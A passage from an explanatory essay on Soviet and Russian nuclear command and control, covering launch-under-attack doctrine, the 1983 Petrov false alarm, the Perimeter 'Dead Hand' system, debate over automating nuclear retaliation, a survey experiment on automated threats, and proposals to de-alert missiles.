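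The designers also tried to prevent an unauthorised launch, requiring that it be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Nobody could have tested whether the finished system met that target. *Strategic Command and Control*, from the Federation of American Scientists, is less reassuring about the Russian system that followed. It describes the General Staff as having direct access to the launch codes and being able to start a missile attack without the politicians' permission, whereas in Podvig's account, politicians must authorise the preliminary command.

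### Launching while the attack is still arriving

By the early 1980s American missiles were becoming accurate enough to threaten even hardened silos, so riding out an attack before retaliating looked less dependable. The Soviet Union responded by preparing to launch while under attack. The General Staff would still wait for the first explosions, but it would launch the surviving missiles before the rest of the attack arrived.

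Waiting for confirmation was possible because even a well-coordinated attack cannot hit every target at once. A silo in one region might have a few minutes between the first explosion elsewhere and the arrival of the warhead aimed at it. To use those minutes, the Soviet Union hardened the missiles, silos and command system so that a missile could take off even after warheads had struck neighbouring silos. Silos were well suited to this plan because launch orders reached them quickly over fixed lines, while mobile missiles were harder to reach. Podvig adds that the silo missiles deployed in the 1980s were kept with their guidance gyroscopes already spinning.

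Launch from under attack gave early warning a larger role, because the sensors could now prompt the preliminary command so that the system was ready when the first warhead landed. The plan also brought back some of the time pressure that ride-out had removed, because leaders who waited too long after the first explosion would lose the missiles it was meant to save. But unlike an American president launching before impact, they would have known the attack was real.

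### 26 September 1983

The best-known test of the Soviet warning system came three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, when relations with Washington were extremely tense. Its satellite network, Oko, had formally entered service only nine months earlier and had seven working satellites at the time. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at the satellites' control centre, Serpukhov-15, southwest of Moscow.

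In the early hours of 26 September the computer reported a missile launch from the United States. Within a few minutes it reported more launches, and the alarm rose to the level of a missile attack. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* describes the later reports as four more Minuteman missiles. The first alarm went automatically to the command centre of the early-warning army, and Podvig thinks it reached the General Staff.

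Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. They also looked at the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not show a launch. Petrov reported to the army command centre that he judged the alarm to be false.

Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. Despite the tension, he thought a sudden American attack unlikely, and he expected a real one to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had produced false alarms before. The ground radars, which should have detected real missiles some minutes later, found nothing. His reasoning was good but not conclusive, because a first wave aimed at command centres might also have been small.

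A commission that reported to the defence minister found that the software had misread the satellite signal in difficult lighting conditions. The designers had wanted computers to assess the signal. According to Ryabikhin, they argued that experts had written and tested the algorithm, while operators were less well trained and subject to emotion. He adds that the designers later removed the visual channel.

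### Whether Petrov prevented a war

According to *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical article from the Russian research institute PIR Center, Petrov's story has been popular in Western media since 1993. In the usual version, he prevented a nuclear war. The Arms Control Association reports that he later said he had defied protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow. According to Physics Today, the Soviet Union would almost certainly have responded to a real attack. Chatham House concludes more broadly that safety depended on humans acting as gatekeepers.

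Podvig agrees that Petrov judged correctly under pressure, but he thinks the danger has been exaggerated. If the computer had already sent the alarm to Moscow, Petrov could not have stopped it. He added his assessment that the alarm was false, and three higher command levels could reach their own view. Podvig expects that they would have recognised the error anyway. There is no sign that the General Staff was preparing to act. If it had believed the warning, its most serious step would have been to involve the leaders in a preliminary command. Everyone would then have waited for explosions, and none would have occurred.

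Part of this argument rests on an absence of evidence, which is weak support when so much of the record is secret. Podvig accepts that the system could technically have launched on warning alone. Even so, a war that night would have required a long series of further mistakes. The General Staff would have had to trust a new satellite system while radars detected nothing, and the leaders would have had to abandon their usual practice of waiting for explosions and decide on an all-out launch over a handful of missiles. Petrov reduced the chance that this series would begin, but the claim that he alone prevented a war goes well beyond the evidence.

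### Other errors, 1975 to 1995

Soviet radars had already sent false reports of attack to Moscow. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a radar site ran its computer in training mode to show a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list of incidents, places the site at Irkutsk. The training data showed an attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

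In March 1979 the Soviet warning system treated the path of an American missile, which technicians used for calibration, as a real attack. Another Soviet false alarm occurred when simulated data entered the live system, and it closely resembled the NORAD failure of November 1979. Neither Soviet alarm started the launch procedure. Soviet officers cancelled the alarm caused by simulated data with less time to spare than NORAD had, but their procedure did not require anyone to order a launch in those minutes.

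In the mid-1970s, a technical malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. Only one, a division-level centre, obeyed. The others recognised the order as an error and ignored the standard procedure.

This is encouraging as evidence of human judgement, but officers who felt free to ignore an order that looked wrong might also have hesitated over a genuine one. The order in this case concerned only readiness, so nobody can tell from it how many of the centres would have refused a launch order with valid codes.

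The last well-known incident came after the Cold War, on 25 January 1995, when scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and reached a height of about 1,500 kilometres. A Russian early-warning radar on the Kola peninsula detected it, and the system apparently produced an alarm. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators, and the rocket was much larger than any previously fired from the site.

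The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear suitcase to consult the military leaders. Podvig doubts this. No disinterested source who knows the system has confirmed that the terminals were active that day, and Podvig cites a letter from Blair as some evidence that officials demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin on the day after the launch. Early press reports were also unreliable. The news agency Interfax reported that Russian defences had shot the rocket down, though Russia had no missile defences in the area, and withdrew the story about an hour later. Whether or not Yeltsin opened the suitcase, no account of the day mentions a preliminary command.

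PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* lists four such American, Soviet and Russian false alarms, each probably lasting under ten minutes. Military officers handled most of them. Officers in both countries had little time, but the Soviet procedure, as Podvig reconstructs it, would have given them longer to correct a mistake.

### Blair's reading

In *MAD Fiction* (2014), Bruce Blair argued that both superpowers were too vulnerable to a decapitating strike to ride out an attack. He thought Soviet leaders would not delegate launch authority to commanders because doing so went against their highly centralised political culture. Instead they dug deep bunkers, built a backup launch system and "followed the US lead" into launch on warning. He believed planners on both sides came to prefer striking first in a crisis because none of these measures was dependable.

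Blair, in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), drew on discussions with Russian experts, including officers who had served on missile launch crews and submarines. Other sources support parts of his case. FAS describes the Soviet command system as built on launch on warning, with procedures that were regularly exercised. Dvorkin (2015), a retired Russian general, lists launch on warning with first strike and retaliation among the options that the Cold War confrontation produced. At the April 1970 arms talks, nine months after the Defence Council's decision, Vladimir Semenov spoke about launching silo missiles on warning.

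Blair also had reason to distrust formal decisions. He quotes General Lee Butler, a former commander of American strategic forces, who said the policy of accepting the first wave of attacks "was never accepted" at the operational level. Soviet officers could have treated the 1969 decision the same way.

Hines's interviews contain evidence for both sides. He found that Soviet officers would have preferred to strike first but were deeply pessimistic about succeeding, and that this led to "extensive preparations for launch-on-tactical-warning and pure retaliation". Podvig's position has changed. In 2006 he treated launch on warning as an option that the Soviet Union had developed and that Russia could use in a crisis, though not in peacetime.

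Some of the disagreement may come from translation. Writers have often translated the Russian term *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, which means launching while an attack is under way, as launch on warning. A launch officer would also have had trouble telling the two postures apart, because under either one he would have trained to fire within minutes, before a warhead reached his own silo. The decision to wait for an explosion somewhere else belonged to Moscow. Blair's interviews with launch officers are therefore good evidence about readiness but weaker evidence about what the leaders intended.

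Podvig has the better evidence for the 1970s, because he names the commission, the date of the decision and the people on each side, and because the procedure he describes would make little sense in a system built to launch on warning. The answer is less certain for the 1980s. By then the Soviet Union had satellites, more radars and missiles that could be launched quickly, and nothing in the system would have stopped leaders who were determined to fire early. Russia's 2020 and 2024 doctrines include reliable data on a missile launch among the conditions for nuclear use, but this shows little about Soviet intentions.

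### Too little time to be worth racing for

According to Podvig, the Soviet Union had less warning than the United States but automated and hurried less during the 1970s. This is the opposite of what we would expect if time pressure drives people out of decisions. One explanation is that saving a few minutes is worthwhile only if leaders can use them. American planners could hope to save the Minuteman missiles by improving sensors and shortening procedures, so each improvement seemed worth making. Soviet planners could speed everything up and still leave their leaders almost no time to think, so they spent the money on hardened silos and dependable communications.

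A country does not need to be slow by temperament to wait for confirmation. In 1969 the commission was choosing between retaliation and a first strike, and nothing suggests that protecting human judgement was its main concern. Soviet leaders gained more time to decide from a strategy they had adopted for other reasons. The United States, with its submarines, could have made a similar choice.

Moscow never explained its procedure to Washington, so the United States did not benefit from knowing about it. An explanation probably would not have persuaded American officials. They had already interpreted the Soviet missiles of the 1970s as an attempt to gain a first-strike capability, and they were sceptical when the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first.

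Waiting also exposed the Soviet Union to the decapitating strike that Blair emphasised. Soviet designers tried to reduce this danger with backup command centres and many separate communication channels. The preliminary command could also give a reserve command post conditional permission to order a launch through Perimeter's command rockets. Like Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders, this permission applied only if the leaders could not be reached and nuclear weapons had exploded, but Soviet leaders would have granted it only after an alarm.

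## Perimeter, the Soviet semi-automatic retaliation system

A Soviet leader who waited for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch might have been killed before giving the order. Soviet engineers built Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand, so that missiles could still receive an order to retaliate after an attack had killed the leaders or cut them off. It combined a reserve command post, equipment for detecting nuclear explosions, and rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. Most accounts agree on this outline but differ on how much the command post's crew had to decide. One former Soviet official described a version in which sensors alone could start the launch.

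### Why the Soviet Union built it

Soviet leaders kept launch authority to themselves, so a strike on Moscow might have prevented any retaliation. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by Pavel Podvig, gives this as the reason for allowing launch orders without a direct command from the leadership. According to *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a page on the journalist David Hoffman's website, Soviet leaders had feared decapitation since Leonid Brezhnev's time in power. Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) made Perimeter widely known.

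Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, an essay that relies heavily on Hoffman, that development began in 1974 and the system entered service in 1985. Beudot lists the American Pershing II among the threats it answered, because Soviet leaders feared the missile could hit Moscow from West Germany within six minutes. The Pershing II cannot have been the original reason, since it first reached Germany in late 1983. The leaders' health was another concern. Brezhnev dreaded having to order a retaliatory strike, and Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country in 1984 and early 1985, spent much of his time in hospital.

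Perimeter also bypassed the missile crews. Beudot reports that many officers who received a launch order during exercises tried to call headquarters to confirm it. The same caution had protected against the mistaken alert order of the mid-1970s, but planners who wanted to guarantee retaliation had reason to see it as a weakness.

### How an order would have reached the missiles

The leaders had to activate the system before it could do anything. After an alarm, or earlier in a serious crisis, the supreme commander could give a command post permission to order retaliation. This permission would probably accompany the preliminary command.

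The officers at the post could use this permission only if their equipment confirmed that they had lost contact with the supreme commander. Detectors also had to register seismic shocks and other effects of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig adds that a reserve post had to establish that the General Staff's central command post was gone. If all these conditions were met, the officers could order a launch with their own authorising codes.

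*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes command rockets that would then fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and codes. The signal could launch missiles from their silos without any action by the regimental crews, even if all other communications had failed. Submarines and bombers could probably receive it too.

The United States had a similar rocket. From the 1960s until 1991, its Emergency Rocket Communications System could broadcast a recorded order to bombers, submarines and missile crews. Its later version used Minuteman missiles with transmitters in place of warheads. American crews still had to check the order and carry it out, whereas Perimeter's signal could fire a silo missile directly.

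### The test of 13 November 1984

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) identified this apparently ordinary test as an exercise of the whole Perimeter system. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated it, and American officials corroborated key details.

According to Blair, General Staff officers in a simulated war room in Leningrad sent a "fail deadly" message to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The message contained part of the codes that kept lower commands from launching missiles, which let the station act on its own. The station sent a launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18, a heavy ICBM, which left its silo and flew to the Kamchatka peninsula.

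Smith's article *The Dead Hand* (2009), which shares its title with Hoffman's book, reports that Western satellites had monitored the launch but nobody paid it much attention. The test showed that one rocket could launch another by radio. Because it involved no nuclear attack, it could not show whether the detectors would recognise one, or what officers in the bunker would do if they believed their country had been destroyed.

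### Whether a person had to act

Blair's article introduced Perimeter to the Western public as a "doomsday machine" that could launch thousands of warheads automatically. The Independent reported his claim the next day with a reference to Dr Strangelove. But Blair had also written that a small team had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and that the rest of the apparatus was "totally automated". He did not say whether the team could refuse to carry them out.

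The other main accounts answer that question differently.

| Account | What would happen once the leaders had activated the system | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Blair, 1993 | A small team carries out mechanical steps while equipment forms and sends the launch order | Interviews with designers and operators |
| Vitalii Kataev, 1995 | Sensors launch the command rockets | His work as an adviser to the Central Committee's defence industry department |
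| Valery Yarynich | Duty officers decide, and they may refuse | His work on the design of the command system |
| Hoffman, 2009 | Three duty officers decide, but a well-drilled crew would probably launch | Research for his book |
| Podvig, 2025 | Someone in the chain of command has to assess the situation, but the crew's freedom is unknown | Soviet documents and Yarynich's 2003 book |

Kataev gave the clearest testimony that Perimeter was fully automated. According to the summary of his interview in *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010), the decision-makers first had to unblock a mechanism that prevented firing. After that, a flash, a seismic shock, radiation or a change in atmospheric density could trigger the command rocket without further human action.

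Some of the confusion comes from the name "Dead Hand". A speaker quoted in Daily Kos (2009) used it only for a fully automatic design, which Soviet planners drew up but abandoned because they thought it too risky to leave the decision to computers. They put officers in a bunker instead, as a "human firewall". Many other writers use "Dead Hand" for the system the planners built.

The abandoned design used a countdown. Once the leaders had activated Perimeter, the command rockets would launch after a set period unless the leaders sent an order to stop. After a false alarm, a living leader could cancel the launch. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, Soviet officials rejected the design partly because they might have been unable to stop the countdown.

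Podvig describes a related idea from Soviet documents of the 1980s. The leaders would switch on an automatic mode during a "threatening period" and tell the adversary they had done so, hoping to discourage a decapitating strike. The documents show that the idea had too little support among the leadership and that the command system never operated this way.

These documents are better evidence than Kataev's interview, and he may have been describing a mode that designers had only proposed. But Hoffman quotes Yarynich, and Podvig relies on his book for the launch conditions, so their agreement against Kataev is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses. As a designer, Yarynich also had an interest in showing that the system was safe. The crew's location is also uncertain. Blair placed the radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow, while Beudot puts the officers under the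 Ural Mountains.

A person most likely had to act before Perimeter could retaliate, but their judgement might have added little. According to Beudot, the officers would have worked through a short checklist, and every item would have indicated that the leaders were probably dead and the country was under nuclear attack. Yarynich called the crew a "last layer of sanity" and thought they might refuse to launch because retaliation would be pointless with half the world already destroyed. Hoffman expected trained officers to press the button. Nobody has published the crew's instructions, which would help settle the matter but would not show how frightened people would behave.

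### The claim that it bought time

Perimeter's makers defended it as a restraint on their own leaders. History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine* quotes Yarynich as saying in 2009, "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military." A leader who fears that an attack will make retaliation impossible has a reason to fire on the first alarm. If he is sure that others can retaliate after his death, he can wait to find out whether the alarm is real.

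A simple calculation shows how this would work. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real and r the chance that retaliation will still be possible if the leader waits. Let C be the harm of launching on a false alarm, and V the harm, as the leader sees it, of failing to retaliate for a real attack. Launching at once is better than waiting only if

p × (1 − r) × V > (1 − p) × C

or, rearranged, if p > C / [C + (1 − r) × V].

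Suppose the leader considers starting a nuclear war by mistake and failing to avenge one equally harmful. If r, the chance that retaliation would still be possible after waiting, is 0, he should launch once he thinks the alarm is more likely than not to be real. If r is 0.9, he should wait unless he is at least 91 per cent sure, and if r is 0.99, at least 99 per cent sure. Most people would think that starting a war by mistake is much worse, which would raise these thresholds further.

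The leader has to believe that r is high. In an interview that the National Security Archive published, the Soviet specialist Surikov said that truly knowledgeable military and civilian leaders did not trust the communications, launch controls or missiles to survive an attack and respond effectively. He concluded that the Soviet Union relied mainly on striking first, but Podvig's evidence on Soviet planning contradicts this. If Surikov was right about the leaders' doubts, Perimeter may have given them little extra patience.

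Podvig dates the Soviet decision to ride out an attack before retaliating to 1969, five years before work on Perimeter began. Beudot, by contrast, writes that Perimeter allowed the Soviet Union to move away from launch on warning. If Podvig's date is right, Perimeter protected an existing policy against the danger that the leaders would die before they could order retaliation.

A more serious problem is that Perimeter could cause a launch by mistake. It would make accidental war less likely only if it prevented more mistaken launches than it caused. If, for example, activating it reduced the chance of leaders firing on a false alarm from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, its crew and equipment would have to cause a mistaken launch in fewer than 1 in 1,000 activations. These figures are hypothetical, and no public record provides real ones.

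Requiring both a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact protects against many faults. An earthquake might trigger a seismic detector, but it would not normally cut off contact with the General Staff. A single nuclear warhead exploding over Moscow could meet both conditions, though, even if another country had launched it by accident. Khromov told Podvig that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single explosion. But if that explosion killed them after they had activated Perimeter, the choice would pass to the duty crew, who might not know how small the attack was.

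### A secret deterrent

Perimeter could have bought Soviet leaders time even if nobody else knew about it, as long as they believed it would work. But it could not deter Americans who did not know it existed, and they might still have expected a strike on Moscow to prevent retaliation.

Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) is built around the same mistake. As Slate describes the plot, the Soviet Union has hidden about 50 hydrogen bombs around the world, wrapped in cobalt to produce long-lasting fallout. They will explode automatically if sensors detect a nuclear attack on Russia, and nobody can stop them. The Soviet government has switched this system on without announcing it, so it cannot deter the American general who orders an unauthorised attack. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, complains that a doomsday machine is pointless if it is kept secret.

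In 1960, Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, imagined a computer-controlled machine of this kind to ridicule the common belief that any nuclear war would be total, immediate and unstoppable. The passage was reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014).

Perimeter was much less extreme, since it used ordinary nuclear missiles and the leaders had to activate it. But the film's criticism of secrecy still applies. The speaker on Daily Kos thought that the Soviet Union made a "dangerous mistake" by hiding a system that could have made Americans more cautious. The proposal to notify the adversary shows that some Soviet officials saw the same problem. But an announcement would have encouraged American planners to look for ways to jam or destroy the command rockets. It might also have frightened American officials more than it reassured them, since they would have had to trust Soviet equipment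 not to malfunction.

### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American writers on nuclear deterrence, argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States needed its own Dead Hand. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), they reasoned that hypersonic missiles, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond to an attack. A first strike might destroy the command system before the president could act, or push him into a bad decision. An automated system would help guarantee retaliation and so deter the attack. Lowther and McGiffin later repeated the argument in an article claiming that America needed a Dead Hand "more than ever".

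Shorter warning is a real danger, as the Joint Chiefs' worst case of 1981 showed, but it does not by itself justify automating the decision to retaliate. American submarines at sea could fire hours after an attack, so the United States most needs a surviving commander with a working radio. Airborne command posts, delegated authority and backup transmitters provide this without leaving the decision to a computer. Automation offers more if the aim is to save the silo-based missiles, but it must then act on warning sensors before any explosion, which Perimeter's designers avoided.

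Critics also doubt that an automated system would be reliable. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the flight-control software that contributed to fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, and the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of value in minutes. The market recovered, but nobody could undo a nuclear launch. Attackers might hack the system, and if it used machine learning, even its designers might be unable to explain its decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that there is no data from nuclear wars on which to train such a system, and that an adversary might manipulate its inputs.

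Even people who favour much wider use of AI usually reject this step. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, one debater supported AI in almost every part of nuclear command, but not in authorising the release of weapons. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* takes the unusual position that Russia needs an automated chain of command but the United States does not. Russia's situation could support this, since it may have less time to confirm an attack and depends more heavily on land-based missiles. But Moscow could reduce its fear of decapitation by strengthening its command posts and communications, without adding the risk of an automatic launch.

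### An experiment on automated threats

Lowther and McGiffin wanted an automated system to deter an attack on the United States, while Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether an aggressor could use one to win a crisis. They started from Thomas Schelling's theory of nuclear brinkmanship, which compares a crisis to a game of chicken between two drivers. A driver who throws away the steering wheel can win because the other driver knows that the first can no longer turn. Threats against a nuclear-armed country are normally hard to believe, since carrying them out would probably bring nuclear retaliation. But a leader who has handed the decision to a computer may seem less able to back down.

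They tested this with an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order.

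The researchers surveyed two groups of the British public through the survey company Prolific, and British members of parliament (MPs) through YouGov. The first public survey also included a vaguer threat for comparison. There were too few MPs to divide into groups, so each read both main versions in random order.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
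| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Expected chance that Russia would carry out its threat | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39 per cent for both versions |
| Support for using force despite the threat | Lower with automation | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 percentage points lower with automation |
| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 percentage points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

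In the first survey, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read that Putin would decide. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent of each group supported using force. Automation did not significantly increase the public's sense of threat from Russia, its support for military spending or its opposition to nuclear disarmament. The researchers had expected all three increases, which would have made automated threats more damaging to Russia in the long run.

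The second survey dropped the sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The effect on willingness to back down could then no longer be distinguished from chance. The first result may have depended partly on bluntly telling people that no human could intervene.

The MPs' answers fit the theory less well. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to make the threat more believable and therefore more effective. The MPs found both threats equally believable but were less willing to defy the automated one. The researchers suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain about how a computer would behave, or that an unprecedented threat would have made backing down easier to justify to voters. They proposed these explanations after seeing the results and have not tested them. With only 117 participants, the survey could also have missed a modest difference in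 credibility.

Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the difference between the public groups to the description of the threat. But the results don't show how a prime minister would act with real cities at risk, after days of argument with allies and military advisers. The MPs read both versions, so they could have guessed what the researchers were comparing. All the respondents were British, and Britain has its own nuclear weapons and a treaty duty to defend Estonia.

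The scenario also told participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the automated system, which removed the hardest problem for a government that wants to make such a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that verifying a real system would be extremely difficult, because no government would want to share its source code and one that expected to gain from the threat would have a reason to bluff. They think a believable possibility that the system exists might still make an opponent hesitate. They also describe the changes in attitude as modest, and they advise NATO countries to strengthen their ability to retaliate and not to build automated launch systems.

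The surveys measured how people might respond to an automated threat, but not whether leaders would accept the loss of control needed to make one. In the closest historical test, Soviet leaders did not adopt the 1980s proposal that would have let them switch on an automatic mode and announce it to their enemy.

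## Proposals to take missiles off high alert

Soviet engineers built Perimeter partly so that leaders could wait without losing the ability to retaliate. After the Cold War, critics of launch on warning instead proposed de-alerting, which means changing weapons or procedures so that a launch takes longer, usually hours or days rather than minutes. De-alerting is meant to give leaders time to find out whether an alarm is real, but it works indirectly, because the delay comes after the decision to launch.

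By the shorter American estimates, a president facing impact at minute 30 can save the Minuteman missiles by ordering their launch before about minute 23. If crews needed a day to ready the missiles, no order given in that half hour could launch them in time, so the president would lose nothing by waiting. In *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (1997), Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel expected that leaders would then have to "wait out any alarm" before choosing a response.

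The delay has to be long to have this effect. If launching took 20 minutes instead of seven, the president would have to decide by minute 10, with less evidence than before. Brown and Lewis warn in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* that slowing some weapons without changing the strategy behind them could increase the pressure on the president.

### The measures and the delay each adds

The simplest measure is for maintenance crews to pin open a safety switch in each Minuteman silo, which cuts the missile off from launch signals. Crews must then return to each silo and remove the pin before its missile can be fired. Bailey and Barish (1998), in *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, a critical study from the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, thought crews could reverse either this measure or the removal of a missile's batteries within hours.

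Removing the warheads takes weeks to reverse, and satellites could see the work. In 1997 the American government preferred this method for Russian missiles due for destruction, but Russian experts replied that they had too little storage space for the warheads. They considered removing the battery that powers a missile's guidance system in flight, or replacing its nose cone with a flat cover that would shelter the warheads but keep the missile from flying. They also considered disabling the gas-powered hinge that opens a silo lid, so that opening it would take a large crane. Bailey and Barish thought that crews could quickly get past a blocked lid with explosives.

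About half the American submarines at sea in 1997 were already on "modified alert" while they travelled to their launch stations. Their crews needed about 18 hours to prepare the missiles for launch, partly because they had to remove flood plates from the launch tubes. Blair and colleagues wanted every submarine to need at least 24 hours, and most to stay out of range of Russian targets. American crews could also take out the missiles' guidance systems and store them on board, but Russian crews could not because they couldn't reach their missiles from inside the submarine.

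A government can also keep its missiles on high alert but stop planning to launch them on warning. Peace Magazine's *Change "Launch on Warning" Policy* proposes retaliating only after a nuclear detonation, with no change in alert status. This policy is close to the Soviet practice that Podvig describes.

| Measure | What it takes to reverse it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pin open the safety switch | Crews enter each silo and remove the pin | Hours |
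| Remove batteries or guidance parts | Crews reinstall them | Hours, if the parts are nearby |
| Disable the silo lid | Crews bring a crane, or use explosives | Disputed |
| Remove the warheads | Crews bring them back from storage and refit them | Weeks |
| Keep submarines on modified alert | Crews prepare the launch tubes and missiles | 18 to 24 hours |
| Keep submarines out of range | Submarines sail back | About two days for each 1,000 nautical miles, at 20 knots |
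| Stop planning to launch on warning | Leaders give the order anyway | None |

### What governments tried

On 27 September 1991, a month after the failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush took American strategic bombers off alert. Many had stood ready for decades to take off within minutes. He also ended the alert of 450 Minuteman II missiles and the missiles on ten Poseidon submarines, all due for destruction under START I, the arms reduction treaty signed that summer. These steps took only a few days. A week later Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev ordered the deactivation of more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines. He also promised to keep his bombers at low readiness and confined rail-based missiles to their bases.

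Bush acted without negotiating. He said that talks on shorter-range weapons "would only perpetuate these systems" (quoted in Kristensen and McKinzie 2012, *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research).

Bailey and Barish thought advocates made too much of these events. They counted only the bombers and some naval cruise missiles as weapons that Bush had de-alerted, because nobody intended to use the Minuteman IIs again. Bombers also had less need of a safeguard against a mistaken launch, because commanders could recall them. Kristensen and McKinzie give more examples. NATO lengthened the time it needed to ready its nuclear-armed fighter-bombers from minutes to weeks in 1995, and to months in 2002. Britain announced in 1998 that its submarine on patrol would need days of notice to fire. Kristensen and McKinzie found that none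 of these changes had been destabilising. The examples show that governments can accept weapons that take longer to launch, but the United States and Russia kept hundreds of other missiles ready to launch throughout.

In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. American missiles were reset to aim at the open ocean, so an accidental launch would do much less harm. But commanders could reload the wartime targets within seconds. Blair and colleagues wrote that a Russian missile launched without a programmed target would switch back to its main wartime target. Kristensen and McKinzie quote an assessment by US Strategic Command, the successor to Strategic Air Command, that retargeting was easy to reverse and had "no deterrent or war fighting impact". The agreement could not prevent a launch on a false alarm, because a leader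 who believed the alarm would have the targets restored.

A shared warning centre was supposed to help with false alarms. Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to exchange data on missile launches, and in 2000 their governments signed a memorandum to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Russian officers puzzled by something like the Norwegian research rocket of 1995 could have checked with American colleagues in the same building. The centre never opened, and the Obama administration tried to revive the idea with little success.

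Podvig doubted that such a centre would help in a crisis. If Russian sensors showed an attack and the American data did not, Russian officers might suspect that the Americans were hiding the attack. American officers had dismissed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 with data from their own sensors, and they would have had less reason to trust reassurance from the suspected attacker.

### The main proposals

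Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel calculated in 1997 that the United States and Russia could together launch more than 5,000 warheads within half an hour. They wanted the United States to move first, because it had the stronger forces and the more dependable command system. Under their plan, it would disable all of its roughly 500 Minuteman III missiles by pinning their switches, and store the warheads of the 50 MX missiles and of eight submarines due for retirement. It would also halve the number of warheads on each remaining submarine missile and replace the most powerful warheads with less powerful ones.

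The plan would have left up to 576 American warheads on six submarines at sea. Russia was to respond by disabling most of its own missiles, but would have kept 128 to 400 warheads on two submarines at sea and a few more on hidden trucks. Blair and colleagues expected most of the work to take a year or two. In the long run, they hoped to store most warheads apart from their missiles.

Podvig (2006) agreed about the danger but thought most of the proposed remedies would not work. A popular idea at the time was for each country to keep only about 500 warheads on alert. He calculated that fewer Russian missiles would survive an American first strike under this arrangement than with the forces of 2005, so Russia would still have a reason to launch on warning. He also opposed helping Russia repair its warning system, because he saw Russian officers' distrust of the system as a safeguard.

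Podvig proposed that both countries keep all their missiles off alert most of the time without revealing when. A missile that is off alert cannot be launched by mistake, even if no one else knows its status. Since either side could secretly return its missiles to alert, an attacker could never be sure of catching them unready. Podvig admitted that engineers would have to invent ways of doing this undetected. Secrecy also limits the benefit, because each country has to assume that its opponent's missiles are ready and has as much reason as before to fear a sudden attack.

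In 2015, a year after Russia seized Crimea, two retired generals proposed that the United States and Russia jointly give up launch on warning. James Cartwright had led U.S. Strategic Command, and Vladimir Dvorkin had headed the research institute of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces. *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (Cartwright and Dvorkin, 2015) estimated that Russian radars would give Moscow ten minutes to respond to a missile fired from a submarine in the Norwegian Sea. The generals wanted both presidents to remove launch on warning from their strategies and stop military exercises that practised it. Detailed verification would follow once relations had improved.

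Dvorkin (2015), in *Stabilizing Decisions*, defended starting with an unverified pledge by citing the retargeting agreement, which he said both sides trusted. That precedent is weak because the agreement required so little of either military. His better argument was that both countries had some forces that could survive an attack, so either could still retaliate if the other cheated. The ban on exercises also matters, because officers who never rehearse a launch on warning would find it harder to carry one out in ten minutes.

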